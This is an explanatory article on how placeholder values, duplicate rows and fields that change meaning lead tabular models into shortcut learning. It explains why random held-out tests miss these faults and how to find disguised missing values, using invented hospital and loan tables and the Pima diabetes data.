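# Shortcut learning from placeholder values, duplicate rows and fields whose meaning changes

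## Three faults in data and why models learn from them

A machine-learning model for tables learns from past cases with known outcomes. Each row of the table describes one case, such as a hospital admission. The columns the model may use are its features, and the column it has to predict is the label. Shortcut learning occurs when a model bases its predictions on a pattern that holds in the available data but may not hold where people later use the model. Three data faults that can create such patterns are placeholder values (ordinary-looking numbers, such as 0 or −1, stored where the true value is unknown), duplicate rows, and fields whose meaning changes while their name and type stay the same.

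During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its predictions move closer to the labels. A loss function ℓ grades each prediction, with a small value for a good one and a large value for a confident mistake. The algorithm tries to make the average over all n training rows as small as possible:

L(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f is the model, xᵢ stands for the features of row i, and yᵢ is its label.

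A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, the usual version for yes-or-no labels, turns the sum into a probability. A decision tree applies a series of thresholds ("age above 60?"). Boosted trees add together many small trees, each correcting errors that the earlier ones left. *Learning Pole Structures of Hadronic States using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) explains this method and uses it in particle physics. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step between them.

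### The faults in a small table

The table below is invented. A hospital wants to predict, one hour after arrival, which patients will need intensive care within 48 hours. Lactate is a blood measurement, and a high value is a warning sign. The triage number is a nurse's rating of how urgent the case was.

| Row | Patient | Admitted | Age | Lactate (mmol/L) | Triage | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
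| 1 | A | March 2023 | 71 | 4.8 | 5 | yes |
| 2 | B | March 2023 | 34 | −1 | 1 | no |
| 3 | C | May 2023 | 58 | 2.9 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | D | August 2023 | 45 | −1 | 2 | no |
| 5 | E | October 2023 | 66 | 1.4 | 3 | yes |
| 6 | E | October 2023 | 66 | 1.4 | 3 | yes |
| 7 | F | January 2024 | 29 | −1 | 5 | no |
| 8 | G | February 2024 | 77 | 5.2 | 1 | yes |

The −1 in rows 2, 4 and 7 means that nobody ordered the lactate test. No real concentration is negative, so the column records both whether the laboratory measured lactate and, if it did, the level. Whether lactate was measured becomes an extra feature that nobody chose to add. A decision tree can isolate this feature with a single threshold anywhere between −1 and 1.4, and here that threshold classifies all eight rows correctly. A linear model has only one weight for the column and treats −1 as a very low lactate.

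Patient E appears twice, perhaps because someone merged two databases. With seven patients, each should contribute a seventh of the average loss, but the copy raises E's share to a quarter. E is also unusual, having gone to intensive care with an unremarkable lactate. A rule that picks out only E (age 66, lactate 1.4) now lowers the loss on two rows instead of one. If one copy ends up among the test rows, the same rule also improves the test score, although it is useless for any other patient.

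In the triage column, the numbers ran from 1 (can wait) to 5 (urgent) until the end of 2023. In January 2024 the hospital reversed the scale, so 1 now means urgent and 5 means can wait. The rule "triage of 3 or more means intensive care" is right for every row from 2023 and wrong for both rows from 2024. Every entry in the column is correct on the scale in use when it was recorded.

If training uses only the six rows from 2023, the rule built on −1 and the rule built on triage give the same prediction in every row, so their average loss is identical, whichever loss function the hospital picks. The formula for L does not depend on how long a pattern will last, so training on those rows gives no reason to choose the rule that will still work after January. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, makes the general point that the algorithm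 receives inputs and labels but no statement of how the inputs should lead to the labels. The problem is worse when the fragile pattern carries information that the durable ones lack, because using it then lowers the loss, and an algorithm that minimises the loss will use it.

### Defining a shortcut

The standard account comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort the decision rules that a model might implement by how far each one carries. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on fresh examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut passes both of those tests and fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution passes there as well. (Geirhos and colleagues apply the word to the rule; many writers also use it for the pattern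 behind the rule.)

One demonstration of shortcut learning used pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network easily classified new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned to classify the objects by position. The network could have solved the original task using position, shape or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), so no test on similar pictures could have shown which it used.

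This definition depends on what the designer intended, which Geirhos and colleagues admit is subjective. For a column of hospital codes, the intention may be unclear. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, instead classify features by how they connect to the label in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. We expect two variables to be statistically associated if an open path through the arrows joins them. A non-shortcut feature is connected to the label only through open paths that stay the same between the training data and the setting where the model is used. A shortcut feature has at least one open path to the label that changes between the two, and an irrelevant feature has no open path to the label in the training data.

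The paper's example is a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays from four hospitals. Cloudy lungs are a non-shortcut feature, since the infection affects lungs at every hospital. A hospital's watermark on the image is a shortcut. Some of the four hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, so the watermark helps predict the disease there, but not at a fifth hospital whose images have no watermark. The number of ribs is an irrelevant feature. The label doesn't have to cause the feature. The two may share a common cause, or the feature may affect the label in one setting but not in the other.

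In tables, therefore, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on where the model is used, and the same column can be harmless in one hospital and misleading in another. Both kinds of predictive feature look alike in the training data, so someone has to know how the data came about to tell them apart. Bellamy and colleagues call their scheme informal because they give no measure of when a path counts as conserved. The scheme also suits duplicate rows poorly, because a copied row adds no arrow to the diagram but distorts how often each kind of case occurs. In the 2024 survey's terms, that would count as a sampling-induced fault rather than one that exists in the world itself.

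*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) describes shortcut learning statistically. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In the training data, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part provides, but in use it adds none. The paper's experiment shows how much a good score can depend on the spurious part. A model used 59 numerical features of a mathematical function to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on it. Both algorithms look only at which of two values is larger, so stretching the function's values without changing their order doesn't affect which algorithm does better, but it does change many of the features. The model's R² (the share of variation it explains) was 0.85 on the original test functions and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to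 features that stretching cannot change scored 0.45 on both.

### Easy patterns against reliable ones

When two rules give the same average loss, something else about the model must determine which one it learns. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

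They built artificial data from two hidden quantities, a core one and a shortcut. The sign of the core quantity matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut matched it no more often. They multiplied each quantity by its own factor and spread it over 100 input columns, so they could amplify the shortcut without making it more reliable. They trained each network on 3,200 examples, then tested it on a grid of 900 probes covering all combinations of the two quantities. They compared its decisions with those of the statistically optimal classifier and counted any greater dependence on the shortcut as bias.

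When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85, amplified 64 times as much as the core, produced a clear bias, which was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear step was enough to create the effect. An image network also relied more on the larger of two coloured objects, even when the smaller one was more predictive.

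Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off for a very wide network with one nonlinear layer. If a is a feature's amplification and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity, the network is biased toward the more amplified feature whenever that feature has the larger product a·μ. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of about 1.28, and 0.85 to about 1.04, so the less predictive feature would need roughly 1.24 times the amplification of the other to bias the network toward it. The derivation assumes very little spread within each class and approximates the network's behaviour, so it is more reliable for the direction of the bias than for its size.

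A badly chosen placeholder can produce this sort of amplification in a real table. Suppose that measured lactate averages 2 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 1, and that 30% of the entries hold −999. The standard deviation of the whole column is then about 459, and nearly all of it reflects whether the test took place. Dividing each column by its standard deviation, the usual remedy, does not change that proportion. A real difference of 1 mmol/L shrinks to about 0.002 units, so a neural network in effect receives a column that shows only whether the value is missing. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) suggests that this matters early in training. It reports that networks readily learn the features with the greatest variance, which in its test on coloured images of handwritten digits was the colour.

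Boosted trees are a partial exception. *Learning Pole Structures of Hadronic States using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* notes that rescaling a column makes no difference to them if the order of its values stays the same, so a placeholder of −999 affects them no more than one of −1. For these models, ease of extraction presumably depends on how many splits a pattern needs, and a placeholder at the edge of a column's range needs only one.

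Linear models are also less safe than they look in the 2023 experiments. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave logistic regression a column that matched the label perfectly. A second column, ten times larger in scale, agreed with the label in about 90% of the 1,000 training rows, and another 298 columns held noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but stayed below 40% on test data where the large column agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

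This happened because, when a linear model can separate the classes completely, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves toward the smallest weights that keep every training row a fixed distance from the boundary. A column on ten times the scale needs a tenth of the weight for the same effect. So the model used the shortcut for most rows and the noise columns to memorise the hundred or so that the shortcut got wrong. Hermann and colleagues' data had overlapping classes and no noise columns with which to memorise rows, which probably explains the milder result. The experiment also shows that the definition in Tanaka and colleagues is too narrow to cover every failure, because the model relied on the shortcut even though it adds nothing once the perfect column is known.

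Puli and colleagues proposed loss functions that push all rows toward the same distance from the boundary, and these reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that the distance to the boundary is only part of the cause. In linear networks with a squared loss, the features of over-represented groups are learned faster and keep more influence after training, even with a penalty that evens out these distances. In their simplest case, a group with share π of the data, whose centre lies at distance 1 from the origin, gets a weight of π/(s² + π), where s² is the average spread within groups. With s² at 0.5, a group holding 40% of the rows gets 0.44 and one holding 10% gets 0.17. With s² at 0.01, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.91. Lim and colleagues studied unbalanced groups, not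 copied records, but copying a group's rows also raises its share, and the formula suggests that duplicates do the most damage when cases within a group vary a lot.

More data helps some models but not others. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) controlled availability with parity puzzles, in which the answer depends on whether a hidden half of a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and longer strings are harder. The experiments combined five easy features that matched the label 60% of the time with one hard feature that always matched it. With 8,000 training examples, neither a plain neural network nor a Transformer (the architecture behind language models) learned to use the perfect feature properly once it spanned 14 bits, and in most versions both failed at ten. An unlimited supply of fresh examples improved the plain network throughout but often made the Transformer worse.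 These were small models trained on synthetic data, and the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, so the comparison is little help in choosing an architecture. It is, however, evidence against assuming that a model will always learn the better pattern if given a larger table.

### Shortcut, leakage and legitimate signal

Leakage is information that is available in training or testing but would not be available in real use, and that inflates the score. If the hospital table had a column for hours on a ventilator, which staff fill in after the transfer to intensive care, that column would predict the label almost perfectly but would be empty one hour after arrival. A copy of a training row among the test rows is also leakage, in the evaluation. A shortcut may well be available in real use, but its connection with the label can fail. A legitimate signal is available too, and there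 is good reason to expect its connection with the label to last.

A −1 recorded because a doctor did not order a lactate test can be leakage, real information or a shortcut, depending on when and where the model is used. If the model runs when the patient arrives, before a doctor has seen them, a −1 taken from old records is leakage because nobody has decided about the test yet. An hour later, a doctor has seen the patient and found no reason to worry, so the −1 carries real information about the patient for as long as ordering habits last. If the hospital starts testing everyone on arrival, or sells the model to a hospital with other habits, the −1 becomes a shortcut.

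Researchers disagree about the middle case. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a correlation spurious if it involves a feature that is not relevant to the intended task, even when the correlation is a lasting fact about the world. Its example is water behind a waterbird. Under this definition, a hospital that wanted predictions from physiology alone would have to reject the missing test as a feature. Bellamy and colleagues would accept it as long as the path holds. Their criterion is more practical for a hospital that mainly wants accurate forecasts, since staff can find out whether the ordering rules are about to change.

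### Why a value is missing

How much a model can learn from a placeholder depends on why the value is missing. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms, a distinction that dates to Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s. Here, M stands for the fact that lactate is missing, V for the patient's true lactate, and X for the columns that are always filled in, such as age and triage.

Values are missing completely at random if the probability of M depends on neither V nor X. An analyser that breaks down on arbitrary days would produce missing values of this kind. If the breakdowns are also unrelated to the label, the −1 is uninformative, and any pattern a model finds between it and the label is due to chance.

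Values are, confusingly, called missing at random if the probability of M depends on X but not on V once X is known. Suppose doctors follow a written rule to order a lactate test for every patient who is over 50 or has an urgent triage code. The −1 alone then predicts the label because it stands in for age and urgency. It adds nothing for a model that already uses those columns well, again provided that the omission has no separate link to the label. The experiments on availability suggest that a model may still rely on the −1, because one threshold on lactate is easier to learn than a rule with two conditions.

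Values are missing not at random if the probability of M depends on V even after accounting for X. Doctors who skip the test because a patient looks well are judging by colour, breathing and alertness, which correlate with lactate but are not in the table. The −1 then carries information that no other column has, and a model trained to minimise average loss will tend to use it.

None of the mechanisms guarantees that the pattern will last, since a written ordering rule can change as easily as an unwritten habit. The table alone cannot show whether values are missing at random or not at random, because the answer depends on the values nobody recorded. To find out, the hospital would have to measure lactate in some patients whose doctors would have skipped the test.

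## Why a held-out test set does not reveal the fault

Developers usually test a trained model on rows they set aside before training, often a random fifth of the data. A model that has only memorised its training rows does badly on this test. But a random split also makes the two sets alike. If 20% of the training rows hold a placeholder, about 20% of the test rows hold it too, with about the same mix of outcomes, so a rule that uses the placeholder raises the score on both sets.

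Such an evaluation is an in-distribution test, meaning that the test rows come from the same source and period as the training rows. Let P stand for the whole process that produced the data, including the staff, the software and the habits of the time. The average loss on the held-out rows estimates

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], for cases (X, Y) drawn from P,

which is the loss to expect on further cases from the same process. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the test as a contract about average performance on future data from P. The contract does not cover a different process Q, such as the same hospital after a change of software. Ten times as many test rows would give a more precise estimate of R_P and still no information about R_Q.

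### A loan model that passes its test

In this invented example, a lender has records of 10,000 past loans. In 20% of them, the income field holds −1 because the applicant supplied no proof of income. Of those borrowers, 40% defaulted, compared with 10% of the rest. Later, a system failure starts assigning −1 to a random 20% of new records, so −1 is no longer related to proof of income.

| Income field | Loans | Defaults before the failure | Defaults after the failure |
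|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 320 (16%) |
| An amount | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 1,280 (16%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,600 (16%) | 1,600 (16%) |

The lender's model uses only the code. It forecasts a 40% chance of default for a record with −1 and 10% for any other. One measure of its quality is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter above a random borrower who repaid (0.5 is chance). Before the failure, half of the defaulters have the code, as do 1,200 of the 8,400 borrowers who repaid (one in seven). The model ranks a pair correctly when the defaulter has the code and the other borrower does not, which happens with probability 1/2 × 6/7 = 0.429. The two forecasts are equal in half of all pairs, and a tie counts as half, which adds 0.25 and brings the AUC to 0.679.

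Log loss grades the probabilities themselves. For each loan, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

- with the code: −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6) = 0.673
- without it: −(0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9) = 0.325
- all loans: 0.2 × 0.673 + 0.8 × 0.325 = 0.395

A constant forecast of 16%, the overall default rate, has a log loss of 0.440, so the code looks useful. It also looks useful on a random test split. Among 2,000 held-out loans, about 400 hold −1, and about 160 of those (40%) end in default. Chance might move that rate by two or three percentage points, but the test AUC and log loss will be close to 0.679 and 0.395. Any other random split of the same records would give similar results.

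After the failure, defaulters and other borrowers have the code equally often, so the AUC falls to 0.5. The model still forecasts 40% and 10%, although 16% of borrowers now default in both groups:

- with the code: −(0.16 ln 0.4 + 0.84 ln 0.6) = 0.576
- without it: −(0.16 ln 0.1 + 0.84 ln 0.9) = 0.457
- all loans: 0.2 × 0.576 + 0.8 × 0.457 = 0.481

The code once lowered the log loss by 0.045 compared with the constant forecast. It now raises the log loss by 0.041, so the lender would do better without the model.

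The figures that a lender is most likely to watch do not change. The field still holds −1 in 20% of records, 16% of borrowers still default, and the mean prediction is still 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. The default rate among loans with the code has changed, but the lender cannot measure that until the new loans have had time to default. Meanwhile, the model predicts a 40% default risk for one applicant in five because of a software error.

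### Equal scores, different models

The loan model failed because it relied on a code that had lowered the loss before the failure. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural. They focus instead on cases where the training data do not favor one rule over another, as in the 2023 rows of the hospital table, where the rules based on −1 and on triage tied. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores.

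Early in an epidemic, for example, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early data are enough to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. Yet in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted simulated data of this kind, the starting value of D in the fitting procedure determined the forecast.

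For larger models, they repeated the same training procedure many times with a small change, usually a new random seed (a number that sets such things as the initial weights and the order of the training rows). They checked that the resulting models scored nearly equally on ordinary held-out data, then ran stress tests, which alter the inputs in a way that matters in practice. If the stress-test scores vary widely and the ordinary scores don't predict them, this indicates that the training data have not determined how the model behaves on the altered inputs.

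Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their seed averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The same study fine-tuned 100 language models to judge how similar two sentences are. They all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test, but the correlation between their treatment of occupations and the share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Even among 1,000 linear models that predicted eye pressure from genetic variants, performance on British test subjects correlated only weakly with performance on other subjects (rank correlation 0.135).

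In the experiment closest to the hospital table, D'Amour and colleagues used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They trained 15 versions of the model, with five random seeds for each of three network types. On the ordinary test, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale that rewards finding true cases without false alarms. The stress test moved each patient's records to a different time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed were affected to very different degrees, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other.

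How much a model relied on when and how often doctors ordered tests depended partly on chance during training. The team notes that neither signal is purely administrative, since kidney function varies over the day. But in a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did equally well on the ordinary test, which suggests that a lender or hospital can sometimes remove an unreliable column without lowering its model's test score.

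These results date from 2020, but newer models show the same effect. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds, starting from the same pretrained weights. The share of words it got wrong varied between seeds by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training corpus and by 8.57 points on a different corpus. The seed with the best score on the first was the worst on the second. A model about four times as large showed the same pattern over three seeds, with spreads of 0.06 and 2.66 points. Doubling and diversifying the training data reduced but did not remove the seed's influence on differences between groups of speakers.

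Choosing the best-scoring model from several training runs therefore does not protect against the fault. Variation between seeds also makes methods harder to compare. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, a 2025 simulation study in medical imaging, found that this variation raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better than another.

### Random and time-ordered tests compared

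A time-ordered split, in which every test row is later than every training row, brings some of the difference between P and Q into the test. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for tables. They first examined 100 datasets commonly used to compare models. Eleven had leakage from preparation errors, near-duplicate rows or unsuitable splits. Another 53 had been collected over time and might have drifted, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a time-ordered split.

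They then assembled eight datasets with timestamps. Four came from public competitions and cover insurance sales, shop discounts, loan defaults and Moscow house prices, and the other four came from a large technology company and cover restaurant cooking times, grocery deliveries, car journeys and the weather. Each has between 103 and 986 columns. They kept the sizes of the training and test sets fixed and changed only whether rows were assigned by date or at random. The table gives each method's average advantage over a plain neural network on the same split.

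| Method | Random split | Time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | +2.02% | +0.91% |
| Several networks averaged, with learned encodings of numbers | +0.96% | +1.28% |
| TabR (looks up similar training rows) | +0.60% | −2.78% |
| One network with learned encodings of numbers | +0.47% | +0.61% |
| Several plain networks averaged | +0.28% | +0.67% |
| Network trained for longer on altered copies of rows | −0.47% | −1.98% |

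XGBoost lost first place and more than half of its margin. TabR fell from third to last, which may be because it relies on similar past cases still being a good guide. Most of TabR's drop came from the weather data alone, while the change for XGBoost was more general. Rubachev and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that boosted trees may benefit from time-related leakage in a random split, where a test row from one Tuesday falls between training rows from the same Tuesday.

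Scores also varied more between random seeds on the later rows, most clearly for house prices, deliveries and discounts, which fits the account of underspecification. But a later test period can be easier than the training period. On the loan-default data, errors fell over time even as the data drifted, so a steady score on later rows does not prove that the model has kept all its skill.

Part of the reshuffling may have come from how Rubachev and colleagues chose their validation rows, which are used to pick the best version of each model. They took the last rows before the test period, so no model trained on the most recent data. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the later test set but drew the validation rows at random. Results improved by 2.17% on average, and the ranking of the models moved closer to that in older benchmarks,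 but scores became much less stable from run to run. Training on the recent rows and validating on the oldest ones, still with the later test set, gave almost the same gain, 2.18%, with far less instability.

A single split by date also captures only one example of how the world changes. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, a 2026 study of clicks on advertisements, found that a random split overstated the AUC of three models by about 0.014 compared with the next time period. With a second starting date, the gap was below 0.001. At both dates, though, the random split made logistic regression's forecast probabilities look about twice as accurate as they were. Someone who checked only the AUC at the second date would have missed this problem.

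*Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, shows why comparisons between time-ordered and other datasets need to account for size. Tabular foundation models, which are pretrained and make predictions for a new table without further training, ranked lower on the time-ordered datasets. But 57% of those datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. Once the analysis accounted for size, time order had no significant effect on the rank of the best foundation model. The 2025 experiment with random and time-ordered splits avoids this problem because it used the same tables at the same size for both.

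### Choosing the split

The right split depends on what the model is for. *Beyond IID* describes two people with the same table of card transactions. Alice wants to find past frauds that nobody has noticed. Her unknown cases come from the same period as her known ones, so a random split suits her, and a time-ordered split would understate her model's performance. Bob wants to stop new frauds as they happen, so a random split would overstate his model's performance.

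| Test rows | What the split can expose | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | Memorised noise | All three faults |
| Later rows | A placeholder or field whose meaning has changed by the test period | Patterns that last through the test period; copies and people on both sides of the cut |
| Rows from another source, such as a new hospital | Codes and habits peculiar to the training sources | Conventions that all the sources share |
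| Rows from new people | Recognition of individuals | Placeholders and changed fields that affect everyone alike |
| Whole groups of duplicates | Credit for memorised copies | Copies that the matching missed; placeholders and changed fields |

The result of a split by time depends on where the cut falls. In the hospital table, a cut at the end of 2023 puts both rows with the reversed triage scale in the test set, where the old rule fails on them. A cut in late January 2024 would put one of those rows in training and weaken the contrast between training and test data. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one. For example, a time-ordered split of one fake-news corpus showed almost no loss in performance.

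Holding out a whole source would expose the hospital watermark in the COVID-19 example. D'Amour and colleagues did something similar when they tested ten models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs on a camera type absent from training. The models differed more on that camera type than on the ordinary test set. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four camera types used in training but not on the fifth. But if every hospital writes −1 for a test that nobody ordered, holding out one hospital reveals little about what would happen if they all changed their ordering rules.

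Splitting the data by person matters when each person supplies several rows. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a model for detecting Parkinson's disease from voice recordings had an AUC of 0.892 when recordings of the same person could fall on both sides of the split, and 0.693 when they could not. The size of this drop is uncertain, since one analysis put it between 0.087 and 0.330 and a more cautious one gave a range that included zero. In a worked example with EEG-like data from 30 subjects, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows accuracy falling from 97.0% to 71.0% once whole subjects are held out. The lower figure is the fair estimate for a device that will be used on new people, though the higher one is fair if the device will keep monitoring the same 30.

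There is also a direct test for this problem, which *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) credits to Chaibub Neto and colleagues. It shuffles the labels to measure how much a model has learned to recognise people. If each person gets somebody else's diagnosis, the model can beat chance on their other recordings only by recognising whose they are.

Duplicates need the same treatment, with all copies of a record on the same side of the split. In a random 80/20 split, if a test row has one duplicate, there is a four in five chance that the duplicate is in the training set. This is a form of leakage, and a review by Kapoor and Narayanan, summarised in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), found leakage of some kind in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines. The wrong split can also change which model looks best. On two datasets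 with grouped rows, *Beyond IID* compared how the models ranked under a random split and a grouped split. The agreement was only 0.49 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

A hospital that wants forecasts for new patients next year needs to split its data by both time and person, so that the test rows are later than the training rows and belong to patients who are not in the training data. Splitting by only one of these can leave the same patients or the same periods in both sets. Splitting by both makes the test set smaller and its results noisier. In the Parkinson's study, some groups of held-out people contained only one or two healthy subjects, so the AUC for a single group was unstable.

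None of these splits would have caught the loan failure if it began after the last record in the table, because the rows coded −1 would still have a 40% default rate. The lender could only have found the weakness in advance by changing the code in the test rows and checking how the model's predictions changed.

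## Finding placeholder values in a table

Before the lender can change the code in its test rows, someone has to notice that −1 is a code and not a real value. This is easy in a column whose real values are never negative, but hard when the placeholder looks like an ordinary entry. Database researchers call this problem disguised missing data. In *FAHES* (2018), Qahtan, Elmagarmid and colleagues checked 100 random tables from repositories such as the US and UK governments' open-data sites by hand and found disguised missing values in more than half.

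### Where placeholders come from

Many placeholder values come from forms. Hua and Pei (2007), in *Cleaning Disguised Missing Data*, give the example of an airline form with "male" already selected, which records a woman as male if she skips the question. A form that requires a date of birth collects many false entries of 1 January, because those are the first options in the day and month menus. People also type placeholders when they don't have the true value. For example, a hospital clerk may have to open a record before the patient's insurance number arrives, and if the database doesn't allow an empty field, the clerk will type something else.

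Surveys use codes on purpose, such as 98 for "don't know" and 99 for "refused". Software also creates placeholders by accident. Many functions return −1 or 0 when a lookup fails, and a program that doesn't check for this stores the number as data. An export tool may write 0 because the file format has no way to leave a whole number blank. An empty date often comes out as 1 January 1970, the day Unix systems count time from.

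One table can contain several placeholder codes with different meanings. The credit-scoring company FICO released records of home-equity credit applicants for a 2018 competition on explaining model predictions. The data dictionary lists −9 for no credit-bureau record, −8 for no usable accounts or inquiries, and −7 for a condition that was not met. In the column for months since the last late payment, −7 means the applicant has no late payment on record. Replacing all three codes with blanks would lose that information, while leaving them as numbers would give applicants with no late payment on record a value close to that of applicants who paid late last month.

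### The Pima diabetes table

The best-known example of undocumented placeholders is the Pima Indians diabetes table, which researchers have used for decades to compare models. Each of its 768 rows gives eight measurements for one woman and a label for diabetes. Several columns use zero as a placeholder, which is evident because no living person has a blood pressure or body mass index of zero. Hua and Pei counted 374 zeros for insulin, 227 for skin-fold thickness, 35 for blood pressure and 11 for body mass index. The glucose column contains another five.

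The UCI repository, which distributed the table, nevertheless described it as complete until 28 February 2011. In its correction, reproduced in a course lesson by the data-science consultancy Win Vector, the repository called it very likely that the zeros stand for missing values but noted that the data's donors never said so. R Documentation's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* now offers a corrected version beside the original. But OpenML's *pima* (2017), a copy since withdrawn as a duplicate, lists 0 missing values in each of its nine columns; an automatic count of empty cells cannot detect zeros used as placeholders.

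The 111 zeros in the pregnancies column, however, can be real values, since many women have never been pregnant. RDocumentation's *Synthetic Pima Indians Diabetes Data*, which describes an artificial replacement for the table, marks 0 as valid in that column. Replacing every zero in the table with a blank would therefore delete valid data.

### Searching by hand

The search should start with the data dictionary, the quickest way to learn about deliberate codes like FICO's. The dictionary may be wrong, as it was for the Pima table, so the next step is to count how often each exact value occurs in each column and look for values that are much more common than nearby ones. Among 10,000 customers, about 27 should have been born on 1 January. If the table has 400, most of those dates are probably placeholders, although the count does not show which ones. The most common value in a column can also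 be a real measurement, such as 70 in the Pima blood-pressure column, a normal reading that occurs 57 times.

The next step is to compare the values in each column with what is physically possible. This catches a negative lactate level or a blood pressure of zero, but not a false date of birth that is still a possible date. Someone who knows the subject has to set the limits, because the same number can be impossible in one column and ordinary in another.

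The next step is to compare sources and periods. A value that only one hospital uses, or that first appears in the week of a software update, probably reflects how staff or software recorded the data. It also helps to check whether suspicious values occur together. Belen's master's thesis, *Detecting Disguised Missing Data* (2009), found that all 35 Pima rows with a blood pressure of 0 also have an insulin of 0, and 33 of them have a skin fold of 0, presumably because staff took few measurements from those women. Once the model is running, an alarm for a known code that becomes more common is also useful.

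The last step is to show the list of suspected placeholders to whoever owns the data. They may know whether one code covers several reasons for a missing value, and when in the process the code enters the record. The timing matters because a code that staff add after the outcome is known would be leakage.

### Searching for a hidden random sample

Ronald Pearson set out the general problem in *The Problem of Disguised Missing Data* (2006). A missing value can show up as an absent record, an explicit marker such as NA, or a placeholder that isn't marked as missing. The formal definition compares a true table, in which some cells are empty, with the recorded table. A cell is disguised if it is empty in the true table but filled in the recorded one. The task is to find those cells using only the recorded table. Pearson looked for outliers and odd distributions, which requires some idea of how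 the column's values should be distributed.

Hua and Pei wanted a method that didn't need this knowledge. They assumed that each column has only one or two common placeholders, and that people leave a field blank more or less at random. If so, the rows with "male" in the airline table are a mixture of real men and a random sample of everyone who skipped the question, while the rows with "female" contain a smaller sample of this kind or none. The method therefore looks for the value whose rows contain the largest group that resembles the whole table.

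To measure resemblance, it uses pairs of values from different columns. The lift of a pair is how often the two values occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated:

lift(a, b) = P(a and b) / (P(a) · P(b))

A group of rows U resembles the table if its lifts are close to those of the whole table. The score adds up all the pairs that occur in U, giving more weight to pairs that are common in the table:

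φ(U) = sum of P(a and b) / (1 + |lift(a, b) − lift_U(a, b)|)

Here P and the plain lift come from the whole table, and lift_U comes from the group. The search then runs as follows.

1. Skip any column in which the rows of most common values already resemble the whole table, since the method could not tell them apart.
2. For a value v, start with all the rows that hold it.
3. Multiply φ by the share of those rows still in the group. Remove the row whose removal raises this product most, and repeat until no removal helps.
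4. Do this for the other values in the column, starting with the most common, and report the one with the highest final product.
5. Have an expert check the suspects.

The expert is necessary because a genuine value can also pass the test. For example, many kinds of people file their tax returns on the last possible day, so the rows with that date may look like a random sample of all taxpayers.

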